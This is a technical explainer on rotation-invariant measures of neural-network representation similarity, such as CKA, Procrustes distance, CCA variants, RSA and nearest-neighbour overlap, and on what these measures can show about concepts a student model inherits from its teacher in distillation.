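# Rotation-invariant measures of representation similarity, and what they can show about concepts passed from teacher to student models

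## Activations, rotations and the question of inheritance

Representation similarity measures score how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is on the same inputs. Researchers use them to follow how networks change during training, to compare architectures, and to judge the results of distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Most of these measures are rotation-invariant, meaning the score stays the same when either network's activity is expressed in rotated coordinates. This makes it possible to compare networks whose individual units do not correspond to one another. A separate question is whether such a score can also show that one network passed a particular piece of knowledge to another, such as the difference between a red-crested and a blue-crested bird.

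### Activation matrices and distillation

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each unit in a layer produces one number, its activation. To compare two networks, a researcher runs both on the same list of n evaluation inputs and records the activations of a chosen layer in a table for each network, with one row per input and one column per unit. This table is the activation matrix, written X for one network and Y for the other. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the same layout. The invented example below has four pictures of birds and a layer of two units; the last two columns hold the same activations after a rotation.

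| Evaluation input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A, red crest | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Bird B, red crest | 1 | 2 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Bird C, blue crest | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bird D, blue crest | 0 | 3 | −2.4 | 1.8 |

The inner product of two rows, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, roughly indicates how similar the layer's responses to the two inputs are. For birds A and B it is 1×1 + 1×2 = 3. The Gram matrix, XX^T, contains the inner product of every pair of rows. For the four birds, its rows are (2, 3, 1, 3), (3, 5, 2, 6), (1, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 6, 3, 9). Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so for n inputs a network with 900 units and one with 1,500 units both give an n by n matrix. One can compare these two matrices even though the activation matrices have different shapes.

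Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In a classifier or language model, the last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2015 method as a sum of two penalties, one for wrong answers on the training data and one for departing from the teacher's probabilities. The second penalty is the KL divergence, the sum over all answers of p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. Other methods also use the teacher's internal representations. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) separates methods that match logits from those that match hidden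 activations and those that match relations between inputs.

### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

The individual numbers in a network's hidden activations depend on a choice of coordinates that the network's function does not fix, so matching them one by one is an unreliable way to check what a student has taken over from its teacher.

Let h, a row of X, be a layer's activation on one input, and let W be the next layer's weights, so that the next layer receives hW. Let Q be any square matrix with Q^T Q = I. Multiplying by Q rotates the space of activations, possibly with a reflection; reordering the units is a special case. If we replace h by hQ and W by Q^T W, the next layer receives (hQ)(Q^T W) = h(QQ^T)W = hW, as before, so everything after it is unchanged too.

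The rotation in the table has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a turn of about 53 degrees. Suppose the next layer has a single unit with weights 2 and 1. For bird B, the unit receives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. After the rotation, bird B's activations are −1.0 and 2.0, the weights become 0.4 and 2.2, and the unit receives −0.4 + 4.4 = 4. If the activations are rotated but the weights are not, the unit receives 0.

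Han ran this check on a two-layer network with 16 hidden units, trained to tell apart two crescent-shaped clouds of points. The rotation changed the outputs by about 10^−14, which is rounding error, when the weights were adjusted, and by as much as 25.5 when they were not.

In a plain multilayer network the cancellation is therefore exact, but the rotated network may need an extra step. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so they cannot produce the −0.2 in the table. The rotated network has to apply Q as a separate linear step after the ReLU, although reordering the units needs no such step. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do not need this extra step in the residual stream, the running vector to which each block of the network adds its result. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, so the weights on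 both sides can absorb the rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on compressing language models, explains that the input weights cancel Q before the block's nonlinear part and the output weights restore it afterwards.

Normalisation can spoil the cancellation in a transformer. The common variant RMSNorm divides the activation vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so normalising and rotating give the same result in either order. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this to prove that one can rotate the whole residual stream, from the first embedding to the output head, without changing the model's output. But practical versions of RMSNorm also multiply each unit by a learned gain. A rotation mixes the units, so each gain then acts on a mixture it was not trained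 for. While the gains stay in place, the cancellation is only approximate for a general rotation. Han traces the error to the spread of the gains, and notes that the cancellation remains exact for reorderings, sign flips and rotations among units with equal gains.

A simple repair is to multiply the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating, which makes the equality exact again. Ashkboos and colleagues do this, as does *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at four-bit precision. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, takes more work because it also subtracts the average over all units, which a rotation does not preserve. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a test with a random rotation of 64 units. Rotating before RMSNorm and undoing the rotation afterwards changed no entry by more than 0.0000017, whereas with LayerNorm the largest change was 0.92. Ashkboos and colleagues move the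 operations that cause this mismatch into neighbouring weights, which turns the LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model.

Every such network has a rotated version with the same outputs. This matters if different training runs arrive at different versions, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect that they do. When the random initial weights favour no direction, as with independent Gaussian draws, applying a fixed rotation to the activations does not change the distribution of training runs. Two networks that start from different random weights therefore have no shared coordinate frame. A distillation loss on outputs does not create one, because it is the same for a student and for the student's rotated version.

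There are exceptions. A student that begins as a copy of the teacher shares the teacher's coordinates at the start. Klabunde and colleagues also point to word embeddings whose builders have given each axis a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Treating rotated versions of these embeddings as equivalent would discard the meanings that make them useful.

The next layer could undo any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Rotations are the narrower class that preserves all lengths and angles. They also preserve the Gram matrix, because (XQ)(XQ)^T = XQQ^T X^T = XX^T. In the bird example, the rotated rows for A and B still have inner product 0.2 + 2.8 = 3. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1, is computed from the two networks' Gram matrices, so rotation does not change it. When Han rotated the activations of layer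 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 896 units per layer, the squared distance between the original and rotated matrices grew to about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1 to machine precision.

The Gram matrix still depends on the evaluation inputs. Han damaged a copy of the same model, then trained it to regain a high CKA with the original. CKA reached 0.998 on text similar to that used in this training and 0.533 on text from another domain.

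### Concepts and linear probes

In this literature, a concept is a property of inputs given by labels, such as the crest colour of a bird. To test whether a layer represents a concept, researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Nielsen and colleagues define the ideal case as follows. Let the concept assign to each input x a probability for each of its C values, and let f(x) be the activation. The concept is linearly encoded in f if there are weights w_c and offsets b_c for each value c such that applying softmax to the numbers w_c · f(x) + b_c gives the concept's probabilities on every input. Probes rarely meet that standard in practice, and the usual evidence that a layer represents a concept is the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on.

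In the table, crest colour sits in unit 1, so a probe with weights 1 and 0 gives 1 for both red-crested birds and 0 for both blue-crested ones. After the rotation, neither unit separates the colours on its own, because each unit's values, ranked from highest to lowest, go red, blue, red, blue. The old probe, carried over unchanged, therefore fails, giving −0.2, −1.0, −0.8 and −2.4. A new probe with weights 0.6 and 0.8 gives exactly 1, 1, 0 and 0 again. This works because the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and rotating the space turns that direction without removing it.

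### What "inherited" can mean

The statement that a student model inherited the concept of crest colour from its teacher combines four claims: the student encodes the concept at all (*presence*), it encodes the concept as the teacher does, up to a change of coordinates (*correspondence*), its outputs rely on the concept (*use*), and it has the concept because of this teacher (*origin*). A later claim can be false even when all the earlier ones are true.

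A student can imitate its teacher's answers well and still lack a concept that is present in the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each picture with one of 33 labelled attributes, so that both class and attribute were linearly readable from a layer of ten units. They then trained students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. The students matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy on the bird classes, but probes for the attributes did only slightly better than chance (about 3 per cent). The KL divergence weights each answer by the teacher's probability for it, so differences among answers with very low teacher probability add almost nothing to the loss, even when they accompany a large change in the arrangement of the activations.

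The class label can be readable from both teacher and student even when their representations of it do not correspond. In another experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, with seven classes and a final layer of two units, the teacher and KL-trained students all classified with 0.999 accuracy, so the label was readable from all of them. But the mean canonical correlation between teacher and student layers, which reaches 1 when a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's, averaged only 0.58. In the example they plot, class 1 lies next to classes 2 and 6 in the teacher but not in the student, so a shift that moves the teacher's activations from class 1 towards class 6 has no obvious counterpart in the student.

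A student may be unable to use a concept even when its activations are a perfect rotated copy of the teacher's. Suppose a student has the rotated activations from the table, and its next layer weights them by −0.8 and 0.6. Crest colour is present, and its geometry is identical to the teacher's. But the direction that carries it, (0.6, 0.8), is at right angles to these weights, so moving along it changes the output by −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Han found a similar failure in a whole model, after re-initialising every decoder layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and training the result only to raise its CKA with the intact model. CKA reached 0.999, but the most likely next word almost never agreed with the original's, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about three million times worse. Han's explanation is that the output head is fitted to activations in a different frame. Han did not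 track any individual concept, so the experiment shows that a model can closely match another's geometry and still lose function in general, not that it fails to use one particular property.

It is easy to take for granted that a concept's origin is the teacher, but inspecting the finished student cannot establish this. The student may have had the concept all along, since two models can agree simply because they learned from similar data. Han also distilled the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 into an undamaged, already pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter version. Matching the teacher's logits lowered the student's perplexity from 21.15 to 20.77, an improvement of under 2 per cent, so the student had nearly all of its skill at predicting that text before distillation. If it also already encoded some concept as the teacher does, and used it, a probe applied only afterwards would confirm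 the concept's presence, and further tests could confirm correspondence and use, even if the teacher had contributed nothing to it.

A rotation-invariant score bears more directly on correspondence than on the other three claims, because it compares the arrangement of activations in the two models without requiring shared coordinates. But it compares the whole activation matrix, and a concept like crest colour may take up only one direction among hundreds. It is therefore unclear whether the score can establish anything about a single named concept.

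## Which measures ignore rotation, and why

What a similarity score can show about a teacher and a student depends on which differences between their activation matrices leave the score unchanged. For most common measures, a line or two of algebra is enough to identify these differences. A few measures look rotation-invariant but are not, and preprocessing can make an invariant measure sensitive to rotation.

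### Invariance to a group of transformations

A similarity measure m takes two activation matrices, X and Y, and returns a number. Klabunde and colleagues call m invariant to a group of transformations if m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), φ′(Y)) for all X and Y and all φ and φ′ in the group. A group is a set of transformations that you can combine and undo without leaving the set. Invariance to rotation means that m(XQ, YR) = m(X, Y) for all orthogonal matrices Q and R, which may differ, even in size.

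A teacher and a student generally don't share a coordinate frame, so a useful measure has to stay the same even when X and Y are rotated by different matrices, Q and R. Rotating both by the same Q doesn't change the squared error, which is the sum of squared differences between the entries of X and Y, but rotating them differently can.

Permutations, which reorder the units, are a special case of rotations. Rotations are a special case of invertible linear maps, which multiply the activations by any invertible matrix A and, unlike rotations, can change the distances and angles between rows.

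Two simpler operations are often added to these. Isotropic scaling multiplies the whole matrix by one positive number, which preserves angles and changes all distances by the same factor. Translation adds the same vector to every row, which preserves distances but changes angles measured from the origin. An invertible linear map followed by a translation is an invertible affine map.

A measure that is invariant to a group of transformations is also invariant to every smaller group inside it, and it cannot distinguish two matrices if a transformation in the group turns one into the other. Combining invariances can enlarge the group more than one might expect. For example, Kornblith and colleagues point out that any measure ignoring both rotation and the separate rescaling of each unit also ignores every invertible linear map. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which writes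 any matrix as a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation.

### Measures built on the Gram matrix

Rotation does not change any measure computed from XX^T and YY^T alone, because (XQ)(XQ)^T = XX^T for any rotation Q. Most common measures can be computed this way.

Linear CKA is the best-known example. The computation has four steps:

1. Subtract from each unit its mean over the evaluation inputs. This step is safe, because centring and then rotating gives the same matrix as rotating and then centring.
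2. Form the Gram matrices K = XX^T and L = YY^T.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the results.
4. Divide by the product of the Frobenius norms of K and L. The Frobenius norm, written ||·||_F, is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices. The sum in step 3, divided by (n−1)^2, is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), an older test statistic for dependence. Scaling up the activations increases HSIC, and step 4 removes that effect.

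The sum in step 3 also equals ||Y^T X||_F^2, the sum of squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. This gives a second formula, which avoids the n by n matrices:

CKA(X, Y) = ||Y^T X||_F^2 / (||X^T X||_F ||Y^T Y||_F)

A second network might represent the same four birds with a single unit, whose activations of 1, 2, 1 and 3 copy the first network's unit 2. After centring, this unit has inner products of −0.5 and 2.75 with the first network's two units, and their squares add up to 7.81. With the rotated version of the first network, the inner products are −2.5 and 1.25, and their squares also add up to 7.81. CKA divides this sum by 2.75 × 3.01 = 8.28 in both cases, which gives 0.94. The score is high even though the second network gives the same activation to red-crested bird A and blue-crested bird C.

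CKA also works with other kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two rows. The Gaussian or RBF kernel is exp(−d^2/(2σ^2)), where d is the distance between the rows and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared distance between rows i and j follows from the Gram matrix as K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. For birds A and B this is 2 + 5 − 6 = 1, before and after the rotation. Gaussian CKA is therefore rotation-invariant for any bandwidth, but its invariance to scaling depends on how one chooses σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so it scales with the activations. With a fixed σ, doubling all activations would change the score.

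Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. Within each network, an inner function scores every pair of the n inputs, which gives an n by n table. An outer function, usually a correlation, then compares the n(n−1)/2 entries below the diagonal in the two networks' tables. If the inner function is Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, each table depends only on the network's Gram matrix K (the cosine is K_ij divided by the square root of K_ii K_jj), so rotation doesn't change the result, whatever the outer function. Rotation also preserves the ranking of each input's neighbours by distance or cosine.

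Several less common measures also ignore rotation, including distance correlation and the relational losses used in distillation, which penalise a student when its pairwise similarities differ from the teacher's.

### Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes distance gets its invariance by searching for the best rotation. It is the smallest value of ||XQ − Y||_F over all orthogonal Q. Expanding the square gives

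||XQ − Y||_F^2 = ||X||_F^2 + ||Y||_F^2 − 2 tr(Q^T X^T Y),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. If X^T Y has the singular value decomposition UΣV^T, the best rotation is Q = UV^T, and the trace then equals the sum of the singular values of X^T Y, known as the nuclear norm.

To prove invariance, suppose we rotate X by R and Y by S before the search. The distance ||XRQ − YS||_F equals ||X(RQS^T) − Y||_F, because rotating both matrices by S^T doesn't change lengths. As Q runs over all rotations, RQS^T does too, so the minimum is the same. Han proves the same result for the relative version, which divides the remaining error by the size of one of the matrices.

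Procrustes distance depends on scale and translation, so researchers usually centre both matrices and divide each by its Frobenius norm first. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, and is 0.26 for the two-unit and one-unit networks above. The definition requires layers of equal width, but researchers can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or use the nuclear-norm formula directly.

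Procrustes distance and linear CKA both depend on the singular values of X^T Y. Procrustes uses their sum, while CKA uses the sum of their squares, so a few large shared directions dominate CKA more strongly.

### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the evaluation inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as units in the narrower layer. The usual score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

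CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map A, including every rotation. Replacing X with XA leaves the same weighted sums available, because the weights A^(−1)w give XAA^(−1)w = Xw. The best correlations are therefore the same.

CCA is closely related to linear CKA. For layers of equal width, the mean squared canonical correlation equals linear CKA computed on whitened activations, where each network's units have been replaced by uncorrelated combinations of equal variance. Without whitening, CKA weights each pair of principal components (the uncorrelated directions of a layer's activations, in order of variance) by the variance they carry in the two networks. CCA gives a direction with a millionth of the largest direction's variance the same weight as the largest, which makes it sensitive to noise. Two variants are designed to reduce this sensitivity, but both are invariant to fewer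 transformations than CCA.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), introduced by Raghu and colleagues in 2017, runs CCA on only the largest principal components, usually enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance. Rotation does not change the values that the inputs take along the principal components, so SVCCA is rotation-invariant. Stretching can change which components are kept, so SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the retained subspace stays the same.

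In the bird example, CCA and SVCCA both give 1 when comparing the two-unit network with a network whose single unit codes crest colour as 1, 1, 0 and 0. Shrinking the two-unit network's crest unit to a twentieth of its size leaves CCA at 1 but lowers SVCCA to 0.30, because the crest direction then carries less than 0.1 per cent of the variance and SVCCA discards it.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, takes a weighted average of all the canonical correlations. The weight of a canonical variable h is the sum of |⟨h, x_j⟩| over the units x_j of the first network. A sum of absolute values depends on the axes. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees preserves its length but raises the sum of its absolute values from 1 to about 1.41. PWCCA is therefore not invariant to rotations of the first network. Rotating the second has no effect, because the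 sum does not include its units.

Kornblith and colleagues show that a small change turns PWCCA into a measure that is invariant to rotations of both networks. Replacing the absolute values in its formula with squares, and the correlations with squared correlations, gives the share of variance in X that a linear regression on Y explains. The order of the units does not affect PWCCA, because it sums over them, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive even to reordering.

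### Where rotation changes the score

RSA in its original form is not rotation-invariant, and it is the exception that is easiest to overlook. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation across units as the inner function. Pearson correlation subtracts from each row its mean across units, which removes the component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), and then takes the cosine. Rotation moves the activations relative to that direction, so it can change the correlation. For the same reason, LayerNorm does not commute with rotation.

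Two inputs with activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a Pearson correlation of −0.5. A rotation can take them to (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), which keeps their lengths and the right angle between them but changes the correlation to 0. A rotation can even put an activation vector exactly on the all-ones direction. Every unit then has the same value, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros and the correlation is undefined. This is true of Bird A before the rotation, when its activations are (1, 1), but not after it.

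The main table in Klabunde and colleagues' survey correctly lists RSA based on Pearson correlation as not rotation-invariant, but an appendix table wrongly lists Pearson correlation as invariant. A researcher who wants a rotation-invariant RSA score can use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity instead.

Unit-by-unit matching is invariant only to reordering the units. It pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other and averages the correlations between paired units. The bird activations and their rotated copy have the same geometry, but the best one-to-one pairing gives an average correlation of 0.66.

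Direct comparisons of raw activations can change even if the neurons are only reordered. After the 53-degree rotation, the cosine similarity between each bird's original and rotated activations is cos 53°, or about 0.6. Squared error is also sensitive to rotation, and some distillation methods use it as a training loss on hidden activations.

In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Han increased the rotation in stages, from none to fully random, which shows how the squared error grows with the rotation.

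| Stage of rotation | Squared error per input | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 11,000 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 69,000 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 250,000 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 490,000 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 700,000 | 0 |

A further loss, built on normalised Gram matrices, also stayed at zero. The zeros confirm the algebra, as expected. The size of the squared error mostly reflects the length of the activation vectors. A random rotation in a space of many dimensions leaves a vector almost at right angles to its original position, so the squared error should be about twice the squared length, which here would be about 350,000. Still, the measurement shows that a feature-matching loss can be as large for two equivalent sets of activations as for two unrelated sets of the same size.

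Preprocessing can also break the invariance, though less visibly. Many pipelines standardise each unit, dividing it by its own standard deviation, before they compute a score. Rotation changes the units and their standard deviations, so standardising rescales the original and rotated activations along different directions. Linear CKA between the bird activations and their rotated copy is 0.87 instead of 1 when both are standardised first.

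No adjustment to CKA can make such a pipeline rotation-invariant. Standardising makes the score independent of each unit's scale, and a measure unaffected by both unit scale and rotation must be unaffected by all invertible linear maps, as CCA is. Centring the units, dividing the whole matrix by one number and scaling each row to unit length all preserve rotation invariance.

### What a perfect score implies

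If the linear CKA of X and Y is 1, their centred Gram matrices are proportional. The centred matrices then have the same left singular vectors and proportional singular values, so X and Y are equal up to rotation, scale and translation, with columns of zeros added to the narrower one if their widths differ. A Procrustes distance of 0 implies the same if it is computed after centring and normalising both matrices. Without those steps, it implies that X and Y are equal up to rotation alone.

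Such a score would establish a lot about correspondence. If the centred matrices satisfy X = cYQ, then for every concept, a probe with weights w on the teacher gives the same outputs as a probe with weights cQw on the student, apart from a constant offset. This holds only for the evaluation inputs, and a score of 0.94 does not guarantee even approximate agreement for each concept, as the bird example showed.

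A perfect RSA score can imply less, depending on the outer function. With Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, a score of 1 means only that both networks rank the pairs of inputs by distance in the same order. With Pearson correlation, it means that one network's distances are a linear function of the other's.

A mean canonical correlation of 1 implies only that every unit of the narrower layer is a linear function of the wider layer's units, but the reverse need not hold. For example, the two-unit bird network and the one-unit network that copies its unit 2 have a CCA score of 1, although crest colour can be read from the first network but not the second.

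When the relation holds in both directions, every linear probe on one model has a counterpart on the other, but a concept may be much more prominent in one model than in the other. Crest colour could account for a quarter of the variance in the teacher and a millionth in the student, and the CCA score would still be 1.

### The dispute over the right invariance

Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo any of them. Rotation-invariant measures do penalise some of these maps. If we multiply the crest unit in the bird example by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function as before, even if the layer ends in a ReLU. CCA between the old and new activations is 1, but linear CKA falls to 0.44.

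Kornblith and colleagues proved a limit on measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. Suppose there are n evaluation inputs, and two activation matrices of the same width, with at least n units, both have rank n. Then some invertible matrix turns one into the other, so such a measure must give both the same score against any third network. It therefore cannot tell networks apart when layers are wide relative to the number of inputs, a limitation that rotation-invariant measures do not have.

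They also argued that how much activations vary along a direction is informative. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes the course of training, but rotating them does not. Networks that start from different random weights also learn similar large principal components. If scale is consistent across training runs, a measure that ignores it loses real information about the representations.

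Their main experiment tested whether a measure can find corresponding layers in different networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, each from different random starting weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer in one copy, they used the measure to find the most similar layer in another.

| Measure | Correct layer found (per cent) |
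|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |

The gap is large, but it did not carry over to transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the 12 sublayers of translation models, using activations from four positions in each sublayer. Mean squared CCA matched sublayers correctly in 88 to 95 per cent of cases and linear CKA in 74 to 96 per cent, with CCA doing better at three of the four positions. The theorem about wide layers did not apply because the evaluation inputs were 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units. The convolutional result is therefore good evidence against CCA for convolutional networks, but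 weaker evidence about which invariance is right in general.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked that a measure not only match layers but also respond when a representation loses information. They deleted principal components, smallest first, from the last layer of the language model BERT and trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two models trained from different random seeds.

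| Measure | Components deleted before detection (per cent) | Fall in probe accuracy by then (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 | 80 to 75 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85 | 80 to 70 |
| Linear CKA | 97 | 80 to 63 |

Chance accuracy was 50 per cent, so the probe had lost more than half its possible advantage over guessing before CKA detected the loss. PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It placed the seventh layers of two differently seeded models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance balanced the two demands best. CKA and Procrustes have the same invariance to rotation, so the difference between them must come from how they weight large and small directions, which the choice of group does not determine. Klabunde and colleagues describe a later benchmark of more than 20 measures on vision, language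 and graph models in which no measure was consistently best.

Another response is to test whether one network can use another's representations, rather than compare their geometry. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) passed activations from the first layers of one trained network through a single affine layer into the remaining layers of another network with the same architecture. When they trained the connecting layer on the task, the joined networks came close to the original accuracy in most cases. The worst joins, after the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-20, reached 80 per cent of it.

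This supports Raghu and colleagues in one respect, since an affine map is enough to make one network's activations usable by another. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that a principal component's variance does not track how much useful information it carries, and that CKA values do not reliably indicate how well a joined network performs. But on later layers, a rotation fitted by Procrustes did as well as the best least-squares linear map, so stretching the activations was not always necessary.

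Some researchers think even rotation invariance is too permissive, because individual units carry meaning. Many early visual units, in brains and in trained networks, respond to edges at a particular orientation, and rotating the representation would mix these responses. The symmetries of a ReLU layer also support this view, because, according to Klabunde and colleagues, the only linear maps that can pass through a ReLU are reorderings and positive rescalings of units.

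Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a result that would make the choice of measure matter much less for hard tasks. Suppose affine maps turn one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, measured before the nonlinearity. A ReLU unit's response bends where its input crosses zero, and an invertible affine map cannot remove the bend. If the task uses that bend, the other network must have a unit that bends in the same place. Each such unit in the first network therefore matches a single unit in the second, up to scale. When a task is hard enough to occupy every unit, networks that agree under the loosest of these comparisons must also agree unit by unit.

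The theorem guarantees a match for only a fraction of units, m/d, where d is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of units the architecture needs to solve the task. If a task needs 100 units and the layer has 1,000, the guarantee covers a tenth of them. Csiszárik and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering units was not enough to match trained networks, which suggests that ordinary networks are often far from that minimum. The exact theorem also assumes perfect affine agreement, although Yamins and Nayebi extend it to approximate agreement.

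Which transformations a measure should ignore depends on what the student is claimed to have inherited. If the claim is only that crest colour is present in a layer, meaning that some linear probe can read it, then a measure sensitive to stretching is stricter than necessary, because no invertible linear map changes whether such a probe exists. If the claim is that crest colour has the same prominence and the same relations to other properties in both models, the measure should ignore rotation but not stretching. If the claim is that a particular unit of the teacher reappears in the student, the measure must be sensitive to rotation.

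### Measures and their invariances

In the table below, "yes" means the score stays the same when each network is transformed separately. Where published summaries differ from the formulas, the entries follow the formulas.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Scaling the whole layer | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
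| Gaussian CKA | yes | yes | no | if σ follows the median distance | yes |
| RSA, Euclidean distance with an outer correlation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RSA, cosine similarity | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| RSA, Pearson correlation across units | yes | no | no | yes | only by the same amount in every unit |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | no | after normalising | after centring |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
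| SVCCA | yes | yes | if the retained subspace is the same | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | yes | only for the network that does not supply the weights | only for the network that does not supply the weights | yes | yes |
| Linear regression, X predicted from Y | yes | yes | for Y only | yes | yes |
| One-to-one matching of units by correlation | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA after standardising each unit | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
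| Cosine between raw activations | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Squared error between raw activations | no | no | no | no | no |

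## How nearest-neighbour overlap responds to rotation

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. With the usual distance measures, rotating a network's representations does not change the overlap. Overlap depends only on which inputs are closest, not on how far apart they are, as CKA and Procrustes distance do. Many distortions that lower CKA therefore leave overlap unchanged, so a perfect overlap between teacher and student is weaker evidence that their representations match than a perfect CKA.

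### Computing the overlap

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, proposed the measure for comparing vision and language models, under the name mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mutual kNN. To compute it:

1. Choose a distance and a number k.
2. In each network, list the k nearest neighbours of every evaluation input, leaving out the input itself.
3. For each input, count the neighbours that appear on both lists and divide by k.
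4. Average the results over all n inputs.

If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two lists for input i, the score is

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The neighbour lists contain only the names of inputs, so the two networks can have different widths. A neighbour is "mutual" if it appears in both networks' lists for the same input. The two inputs do not have to be neighbours of each other.

The table below compares the two-unit bird network with the one-unit network that copies its unit 2, using Euclidean distance and k = 1. Ties go to the bird whose name comes first alphabetically.

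| Bird | Nearest, two-unit network | Nearest, one-unit network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (tied with C) | C | 0 |
| B | A | A (tied with C and D) | 1 |
| C | A | A | 1 |
| D | B | B | 1 |

The overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) notes that random lists would share k/(n−1) of their neighbours on average. Here that is 0.33.

### Jaccard similarity, rank similarity and spanning trees

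Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear on at least one of the two lists. If two lists of k neighbours share s of them, the Jaccard similarity is s/(2k − s). With k = 10 and s = 5, the overlap is 5/10, or 0.50, but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

The two scores can also rank pairs of networks differently. If half the inputs keep all their neighbours and the other half keep none, both scores are 0.50. If every input keeps half its neighbours, the overlap is still 0.50 but the Jaccard similarity falls to 0.33.

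Papers use these names inconsistently. Huh and colleagues describe mutual kNN in a table as intersection over union, which is Jaccard similarity, but their formula divides by k. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls its score "k-NN overlap" but computes Jaccard similarity. Readers have to check the formulas before comparing scores from different papers.

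Unlike either of these scores, rank similarity depends on the order of neighbours within a list. According to Klabunde and colleagues, a shared neighbour with rank r in one network and r′ in the other contributes 2/((1 + |r − r′|)(r + r′)). Rank similarity is the sum of these contributions divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of shared neighbours. If two networks list the same two neighbours in opposite order, their overlap is 1 but their rank similarity is 0.44.

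Rank similarity covers only the shared neighbours, so it can be 1 even when two lists of ten share a single input, if that input comes first on both. A combined version multiplies rank similarity by Jaccard similarity, which gives 1/19, or about 0.05, in this case. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, also includes second-order cosine similarity, which compares an input's cosine similarities to all the neighbours on either list.

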